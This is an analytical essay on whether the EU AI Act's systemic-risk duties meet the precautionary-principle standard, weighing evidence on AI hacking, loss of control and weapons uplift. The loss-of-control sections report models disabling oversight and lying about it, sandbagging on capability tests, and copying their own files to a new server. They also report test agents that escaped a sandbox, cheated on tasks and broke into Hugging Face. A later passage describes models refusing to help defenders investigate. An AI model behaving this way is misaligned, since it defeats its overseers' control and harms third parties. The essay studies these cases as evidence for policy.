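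The EU courts can annul a measure when the science behind it is poor, as they did with the classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The Commission had classified it as a suspected human carcinogen, relying on an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee. One study, known as the Heinrich study, was a decisive part of that opinion. According to Chambers' *Titanium dioxide*, the General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the committee had not properly accounted for particle density when it interpreted the study. By relying on the opinion, the Commission made the same manifest error. France and the Commission appealed with the support of the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, but the Court upheld the annulment.

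This dispute was about classifying a hazard, not a precautionary ban, but it refines the Pfizer test. An authority can act on incomplete evidence, but it must correctly interpret the evidence it relies on. If the AI Office restricted a model because of one test of its hacking ability, and the testers had misinterpreted the results, the provider would have a good argument in court.

### "Possible" and "reasonably foreseeable"

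Articles 3(65) and 55, which create the systemic-risk duties, do not name the precautionary principle, and neither does Recital 110. The principle can still apply to them. *Fact or Fiction* analyses the Blaise case, in which the Court of Justice examined what the principle requires of the EU legislature when it writes pesticide rules. The Court upheld those rules in 2019. A provider challenging the AI Act could likewise argue that the legislature had acted on conjecture, although judges give legislators wide discretion.

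Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" that "may stem from" their models. This duty is limited to harms that meet the legal definition of "systemic risk", although the quoted words, read alone, could cover any harm somebody can imagine. On the more natural reading, "possible" refers to what a provider does not yet know about its own model. For example, it is reasonably foreseeable that advanced models could help criminals to attack hospitals, and the provider has to find out whether its own model could.

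The AI Act's definition of systemic risk limits how speculative a harm can be. Article 3(2) makes probability part of every risk, and the Court similarly held in Pfizer that a risk involves some probability of harm. Article 3(65) covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a provider cannot avoid the duties by arguing that a harm has not yet happened. But the word "reasonably" excludes harms that a careful provider would have no grounds to expect.

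A risk can also qualify as systemic because of the models' "reach", and on a literal reading the words "reasonably foreseeable" do not apply to that alternative. A provider could then face a duty over a widely used model whose negative effects were hard to foresee. The general definition of risk would still require some probability of harm, which would rule out most such cases.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann compares the foreseeability standard for misuse of AI systems to negligence law and asks what a reasonable provider with current knowledge ought to predict. But a negligence claim usually follows an injury, while the provider of an AI system has to think ahead. Applied to models, his approach would make a provider responsible for harms that published research had already pointed to, but not for harms that nobody had reason to expect.

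Teichmann also describes how the Act combines precaution with proportionality, the principle that a burden should not exceed what its purpose requires. He places the outright bans, such as the one on social scoring by governments, at the precautionary end. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell them if they first reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Everything else faces lighter duties or none. His account of the bans is not entirely convincing, because one can reject social scoring as an affront to human dignity without being uncertain about its effects. His middle category is more helpful here. The systemic-risk duties fall outside his tiers, which classify AI systems, but they work much like the rules for high-risk systems, since the provider can sell its model after assessing and reducing the risks. Teichmann also notes that harms to rights such as privacy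 are hard to quantify, and that deciding how much of them to tolerate takes political and ethical judgement. The lack of a probability is therefore a common problem under the Act and is not limited to catastrophes.

### The Code's forecasts

The Code is more openly precautionary. Recital (g) includes the precautionary principle and a request that signatories extrapolate trends. The Code also relies on forecasts in the risk scenarios of Measure 2.2 and in the Measure 1.1 estimates of when a company will reach the next risk tier.

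The maker of Larch, the imaginary model from the walk through the Code, might report a 30% chance that its next model will reach the third cyber tier within a year. Samwald and colleagues allow the estimate to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company can base it on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company has to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

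A forecast of a model's capabilities can be more than conjecture. If successive models' scores on a hacking test have risen steadily for two years, a projection for the next six months has some scientific support, although the trend may not continue. A scenario has less weight because it only describes a path that harm might take. Its support has to come from testing the steps. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that means testing whether the model can find the flaw, write the attack code and get past the hospital's defences. The Code connects scenarios to tests in this way, so a signatory that follows it properly, rather than stopping at scenarios, should gather the sort of evidence that the Court looked for in Pfizer.

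### Does a duty to investigate need less evidence than a ban?

Defenders of the duties can reply that Pfizer faced a much heavier burden than AI companies do. The Council banned its product from animal feed, whereas Article 55 mostly requires providers to test their models and manage the risks they find. It seems reasonable to demand less evidence for a lighter burden.

The Commission's communication supports this reply. It lists responses to an uncertain risk, from binding law to a research project or a recommendation, and says that a total ban may be disproportionate. There is also a practical argument for requiring tests before danger is proven, since hardly anyone outside the company can examine a new model before release. If the law required proof of danger first, the company would never have to produce the evidence.

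But an investigation also needs some grounds. The European Commission links the decision to examine a possible hazard to "a less theoretical and more concrete perception of the risk". Without such a limit, a provider could spend forever checking its model for harms for which there is no evidence. The Code's open search for risks is wide, with examples that extend to animal welfare, but it is tolerable because a company can drop a listed risk once it finds that the risk isn't systemic, and because the depth of scrutiny should be proportionate to the danger.

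A more serious difficulty is that providers must mitigate the risks as well as investigate them. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which in practice can amount to a temporary, self-imposed ban.

The reply still holds if the company stops because of what it found. When Larch broke into a test network and its safeguards failed within an afternoon, its maker had concrete evidence about that model, so the heavier burden followed stronger evidence. That order no longer holds when the restriction rests on a forecast. Samwald and colleagues also require signatories to act before proceeding if the risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon" unacceptable. A company that expects unacceptable risks within a few months could therefore have to hold back a model that passes today's tests. To justify that restriction,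 the forecast would need about as much support as the Council had for its ban, and a vague worry about future models would be too little.

Under Recital (a) of the Code, signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk by simpler means. However, the Court recognised in Pfizer that scientists cannot prove the complete absence of risk. The recital is defensible as a rule about the quality of tests, but it would be hard to defend as a reason to withhold a model until someone proves it harmless.

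Pfizer also differs from the AI Act in that the public institutions had to assess the risk, while Article 55 gives that task to the provider. The European Commission accepts in its communication that authorities may require a producer to supply the evidence in specific cases, such as proving a medicine safe before selling it. But it adds that this "cannot be made a general rule". The systemic-risk duties apply to a small class of models, so they look more like a specific case than a general rule.

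### What each mistake costs

When a risk is uncertain, regulators can err by requiring tests for a danger that turns out not to exist, or by failing to require tests for one that does.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Larch poses a particular risk. If it does, and nobody tests for it, the harm will cost society 10 billion euros. Testing costs 20 million euros whether or not the risk is real. If the risk is real, testing and the safeguards that follow prevent half the harm, saving 5 billion euros. This example ignores the chance of a false alarm for now.

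Testing has a 99% chance of wasting 20 million euros, an expected loss of 19.8 million. Not testing has a 1% chance of forgoing a net saving of 4.98 billion euros (5 billion minus the 20 million spent on tests), an expected loss of 49.8 million. Testing is therefore better by 30 million euros on average, even though it will almost certainly find nothing.

More generally, if *p* is the probability that the risk is real, *e* the share of the harm that testing prevents, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of testing, then testing is worthwhile when:

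*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

With these figures the break-even probability is 0.4%. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €50 million | €20 million | Test |
| The probability is 0.1% | €5 million | €20 million | Don't test |
| The harm is €1 billion | €5 million | €20 million | Don't test |
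| Testing prevents a tenth of the harm | €10 million | €20 million | Don't test |
| 5% of harmless models fail the test, at a cost of €1 billion each | €50 million | €69.5 million | Don't test |

Testing might prevent only a tenth of the harm if the tests are poor, or if criminals can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. The last row shows why a duty to test can be cheap even when a duty to act on weak test results is expensive. False alarms cost an expected 49.5 million euros, more than twice as much as the tests, because each one keeps a harmless and useful model off the market.

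The example gives a euro of harm the same weight as a euro spent on testing. EU law does not quite do that, because the European Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations. Giving the harm more weight lowers the break-even probability.

All of this depends on having a probability. Suppose experts can say only that it lies between 0.01% and 5%. The expected harm prevented is then between 500,000 and 250 million euros, a range too wide to show whether testing is worth its cost. Taking an average doesn't help much. The ordinary midpoint is about 2.5%, which makes testing worth 125 million euros. The geometric midpoint, which treats each tenfold change as an equal step, is about 0.22%, which makes it worth 11 million. Testing is justified at the first value but not at the second, and there may be no evidence for preferring either. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor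 warn against basing policies on such numbers.

One way round it is to ignore probability and choose the option with the smaller worst-case regret. Testing can waste 20 million euros, while not testing can forgo almost 5 billion, so this rule favours testing. But it would also favour testing for any large enough disaster that someone could describe. Expected values have a similar weakness. If the imagined harm is 10 trillion euros, the break-even probability drops to four in a million, and nobody can show that the true probability is lower.

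Under the Pfizer test, the institutions must have scientific support for a risk before they weigh its costs. A risk based on pure conjecture fails at that stage, however large the imagined harm. If a risk has some support but no reliable probability, cheap tests are easier to justify than expensive ones. A quick automated screen that cost 1 million euros and prevented half of a 10-billion-euro harm would break even at a probability of 0.02%. Its results would also help the company decide whether to pay for the full 20-million-euro study.

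## How strong is the evidence for AI cyberattacks and loss of control?

Under the Pfizer test, a risk needs scientific support before anyone weighs its potential harm. Cyber offence and loss of control are two of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess. Scientific support for them was thin when EU legislators agreed the Act in December 2023, was mixed when the Code appeared in July 2025, and has grown a great deal since.

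The broadest survey of this evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio chaired it and also helped chair the work on the Code's safety chapter, so the two documents may share an outlook. But the report recommends no policies, and its contributors included Sayash Kapoor, in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, though neither necessarily agrees with everything in it. It covers evidence published before December 2025. Some of its findings on hacking were out of date within six months.

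### Cyber offence before the Code

When the EU agreed the AI Act in December 2023, the case for regulating AI cyberattacks rested mostly on inference. Language models could write software and attackers need software, so better models would probably help attackers. But Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that even in spring 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. In the Bletchley Park declaration of November 2023, governments nevertheless named cybersecurity and problems of control among the particular risks of the most advanced models.

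A company that called AI cyberattacks speculative in 2023 therefore had a reasonable argument about what models could do, but a weaker one about the causal path, which was easy to describe and test.

Test results had begun to change by July 2025, when the Code appeared. The institute, a government body, sets "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition in which AI systems searched real software for flaws. One system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and the search also turned up others that nobody had planted.

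Progress was uneven, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. When Kaplan announced Meta's refusal, a critic could still call models unreliable hackers, but the evidence no longer supported saying that they lacked the relevant skills.

### What Claude Mythos Preview did in tests

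Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software.

The AI Security Institute tested the model independently, and it completed 73% of the expert-level challenges. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also built simulations of whole networks. In one of these, "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus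 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed the second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents a network that runs industrial equipment. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute reports what happened when it tested a newer version of the same model:

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
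| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, almost a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the institute could no longer measure their limits properly, partly because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

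An important limitation of these results is that the simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the models to attack and given them a way in. It concludes that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended company networks, but that it is uncertain how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Epoch AI reports a related argument, that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks. Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that Mythos is uniquely dangerous, but if cheaper models can do the same things, more people can misuse them. LeCun's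 argument is a bigger problem for the Act's definition of systemic risk, which seems to exclude dangers that small models pose equally.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000. Digital signatures let a web browser check that it has reached a genuine website. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it over two years. The one researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management.

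The attack halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended. Doubling the key length would have removed much of its appeal, and the designers withdrew it.

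No harm followed, because nobody was using HAWK yet. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) considers the episode good news because the review process found the flaw before anyone relied on the scheme. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, calls the results early but worth watching. In a second project, Mythos Preview found an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack is at least 200 times faster than the previous best, but it is still far too slow to use and does not affect the full cipher.

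The HAWK result is therefore evidence of ability, not misuse. The model found something that specialists had missed, so its skill went beyond repeating published attacks. The result also shows how quickly evidence in this field goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. Five months later, Anthropic reported that models had gone in a year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws in designs that had survived years of expert review. A signatory that judged this risk in July 2025 only by what its models could already do would have missed it, which supports the Code's use of forecasts.

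### Are criminals using these abilities?

Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their attacks. Underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools to people who could not build their own. In November 2025 a developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio* identifies the tool they used as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and reports that the attackers allegedly belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

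The 80–90% figure describes only how the attackers divided up the work, not how much damage they did or whether they would have failed without AI.

Evidence about AI's total effect on cyberattacks is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite industry figures showing that ten major ransomware groups stole 92.7% more data than before, and that ransomware attacks on industrial companies rose by 87% in a year. They judge that AI's contribution to such data thefts was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Some of the increase in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether AI has made cyberattacks as a whole more frequent or more severe.

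One recent theft is a good reason for caution about what counts as an AI cyberattack. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A Futurism report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The tool belonged to Binance, and in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

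If Segal is right, the theft is evidence that companies create weaknesses when they give AI tools access to sensitive systems. That is a real danger, but the Code describes a different one, in which a model gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack. Defenders of the duties should not count the $6.3 billion as damage by AI-assisted hackers unless someone can show that the attackers' own use of AI made a difference.

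None of these cases involved the kind of disaster that the Code describes, such as an AI-run attack that disables critical infrastructure. But there is solid evidence for the causal path to such a disaster from tests of its separate steps, simulations of whole attacks and at least one mostly automated intrusion. Calling this risk unproven was fair in 2023 and partly fair in 2025. Today, only the size and frequency of the harm are still unproven.

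### Loss of control before 2026

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly than the Code does. In their scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions have to come together:

- The system has the abilities it needs, such as planning over long periods and evading oversight.
- It tends to use those abilities against the wishes of the people responsible for it.
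- People deploy it where it has the access and the opportunity to do harm.

Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried about something like loss of control, but the evidence was still mostly theoretical when the EU agreed the Act in December 2023. In some small experiments, AI systems had learned the wrong goal. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Chatbots also occasionally made alarming statements, such as one that told a user early in 2023 that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, though it had no means of doing so. It was therefore accurate to call loss of control speculative at the time.

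By July 2025 researchers had seen more worrying behaviour in the laboratory. Some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied files to a new server after being led to believe that they were its own code and parameters.

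These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but the researchers designed the situations to bring it out. Telling a model to succeed at all costs is close to telling it to ignore restrictions. Models were also poor at much of what a lasting escape would require. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current AI systems show early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think even human extinction is a plausible outcome. They knew of no real-world case in which an AI system had carried out a whole cyberattack without human involvement.

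### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts over a million AI models and datasets on its platform. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that part of its systems had been broken into, in an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

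OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never intended to release, could hack. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters its products use to block hacking. The models were supposed to have no internet access. On 8 July they began to get round that restriction, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

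Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains that they were trying to cheat on the test, which included some impossible tasks. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

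The harm was real but modest. The models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and several credentials, downloaded four private collections of code, and used a few accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

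Its investigators needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused to help because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The investigators switched to an openly available model, which they ran on their own computers. Refusals of this kind are one of the safeguards that the Code suggests, so a provider that mitigates cyber risk crudely can obstruct the people defending against it.

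OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service in May, and some had reached the internet by 26 May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to a hacking test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. Staff took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face a day later. The company accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

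### A loss of control or a badly built laboratory?

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) makes the best case against treating the incident as a warning about uncontrollable machines. Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, built its containment badly and exposed another company to harm. She says the company then described this failure as proof of how powerful its models were, shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public. Dan Guido, one of the security experts she cites, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

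Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes a similar view in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She argues that basic engineering would have prevented the incident, and that attributing autonomy or intent to the models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

Sceptics can also point to earlier accidents with much simpler software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student wrote to measure the size of the early internet. A coding mistake made it spread out of control and disable some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. If a program with no intelligence can escape its maker and do more damage than OpenAI's models did, an escape alone is weak evidence about the dangers of advanced AI. The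 article recommends better ways to respond to such accidents and warns against reflexively banning whole categories of experiment.

These critics are right about OpenAI's engineering, and "rogue" is a misleading word for models that a company had told to hack. But the worm repeated steps its author had written, whereas OpenAI's models chose a target nobody had given them, discovered previously unknown flaws and found a new route after the company closed the old one. Those abilities make a containment mistake more dangerous than it would be with ordinary software.

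People can also lose control of a model through bad engineering. The Code's test is whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut it down, which does not depend on whether the model has intentions. If a leading AI company could overlook two months of warnings, other companies can too. Klonick concedes that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, since enthusiasts had dismissed this scenario as speculative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the incident as documented evidence of loss of control, and One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* concludes that such risks "are not hypothetical".

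Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. It does not meet the one Bengio and colleagues use, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI stopped the test soon after it understood the problem and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, although on 29 July it found one more copy still running. The incident comes closer to the Code's definition. For about twelve days, the models acted outside anyone's direction, mainly because nobody responsible for them knew what they were doing. "Brief and recoverable loss of control" therefore seems a fair description, but it would be wrong to call the incident a catastrophe narrowly avoided.

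The sceptical reading weakens the case for the EU's duties less than one might expect. Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal tests and clear liability for harm to outsiders. Article 55 and the Code already contain versions of the first three, though it is a separate question whether they applied to this internal test. Her argument counts mainly against measures based on the idea of an unstoppable machine, such as the "kill switch" that two members of the US Congress proposed the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after that disclosure (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

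### From a mechanism to a probability

The incident shows that a model can leave its test environment and harm a third party without anyone intending it. It is much harder to estimate how often this will happen or how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

OpenAI calls the event an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled agents. It later measured how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is good evidence that the risk is lower in ordinary products, but the incident happened in a laboratory, where companies run their most capable models with the fewest restrictions.

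A further failure soon made the word "outlier" harder to defend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The incident came two months after the company began tightening its controls. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models, and it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause can also be read more favourably, because this time OpenAI stopped its own work, whereas in June its staff had let the test continue.

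A few failures at one company are not enough to establish how often models escape. Researchers would also need to know how many comparable tests, at OpenAI and elsewhere, ended without trouble. The 700 agents do not count as 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they shared messages and followed one another's lead.

Even a good estimate of that rate would cover only some of the steps to a catastrophe. Suppose four things must happen in turn: a model leaves its environment, nobody notices in time, the model survives attempts to shut it down, and it then causes harm on a massive scale. Suppose also that two people in 2023 both give the first step a 10% chance. The more pessimistic one gives each later step 10% as well, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, while the other gives each later step 1%, which puts it at 1 in 10 million.

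After July 2026, both treat the first step as practically certain to happen again somewhere. Their estimates rise tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, but still differ by a factor of a thousand. OpenAI took eleven days to notice the activity, which should make both more worried about the second step, but they have learned very little about the last two steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policies based on such probabilities therefore still holds after the incident, but one can no longer claim that nobody has shown any mechanism. Better records of escapes, and of how quickly companies detect them, would narrow the disagreement over the first two steps. The other two are harder to study, because researchers can test whether a model resists shutdown only when they are confident that they can still shut it down.

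## How strong is the evidence for weapons assistance and mass manipulation?

The evidence on the other two specified risks, weapons assistance and mass manipulation, comes from harmless laboratory work, written plans that nobody carries out, and opinion surveys. Researchers rely on these substitutes because they can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon or swing a real election, whereas they can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network.

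Most of the weapons studies measure uplift. Researchers randomly split people into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use a model and the internet, and the other only the internet, because an attacker can already use a search engine. If 30 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 out of 100 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or 1.5-fold.

Small groups can differ by luck, so researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. They usually call a result statistically significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. A result that isn't significant may mean that the model made no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. Much of the argument about biological weapons is over which explanation is correct.

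### The first biological studies

OpenAI published an early uplift study in January 2024. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave about half of each group access to GPT-4 while they answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Biologists with access scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

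RAND, a US research institute, reported a similar result in the same month. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and experts judged how viable the plans were (summarised in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). If the model made no difference, there would be a 64% chance of a gap at least as large as the one RAND found.

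Both studies tested models from 2023 and appeared just after EU legislators had agreed on the AI Act. The risk of AI-assisted biological weapons was unproven at that point, although neither study was large enough to rule it out.

### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests soon produced more alarming results. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which 57 novices worked through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Novices with access to a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, a figure that also appears in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

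The research organisation Active Site tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight-week trial, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They attempted harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no training in laboratory techniques. One group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

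| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completion rate that forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to completing the core tasks, and the gap in growing cells narrowly missed significance. But participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

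So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic uplift from mid-2025 models, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

The Code lets signatories base their risk estimates partly on expert predictions, which can be badly wrong. Specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated the assisted group's success by a factor of five. However, testing only what models could already do would have understated the danger on HAWK.

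### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

A test question usually comes from an expert who has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and recognise a bad answer. Some people in the trial barely used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills such as keeping samples sterile that are easier to copy from a video than from a written explanation.

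Many commentators concluded that hands-on skill, or "tacit knowledge", was the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, assembling DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right components, of whom 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 then used the right components and method, so the success rate for the manual part was as high as 41%, not 21%. Many of the others had failed at a step done entirely on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice.

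This matters because bad advice is a barrier that better models remove. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats. Their prediction of greater uplift still needs to be tested in a new trial with current models.

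People with some training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and spot errors. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise when they used a model and 0.37 when they did not, a significant difference, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with trained biologists in a laboratory.

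### Amazon's test of all four weapon types

The Code's first specified risk also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers have studied much less than biological ones. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested an unreleased model on all four types. Their 527 non-expert participants wrote attack plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used the model. Some participants used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and then revised that plan with its help.

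Amazon decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

| Weapon type | Assisted plans with expert-level instruction from the model | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

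The model often gave expert-level instruction on chemical weapons without materially improving the plans, which is another reason not to infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers. For radiological weapons, Amazon trained the model to resist the relevant requests, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the threshold. Amazon has signed the Code, which requires a similar cycle of testing, mitigation and retesting.

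Nobody carried out the plans in the study, so the graders' estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed are informed guesses. A plan can also improve by a tenth of the scale and still be useless.

### From better skills to an outbreak

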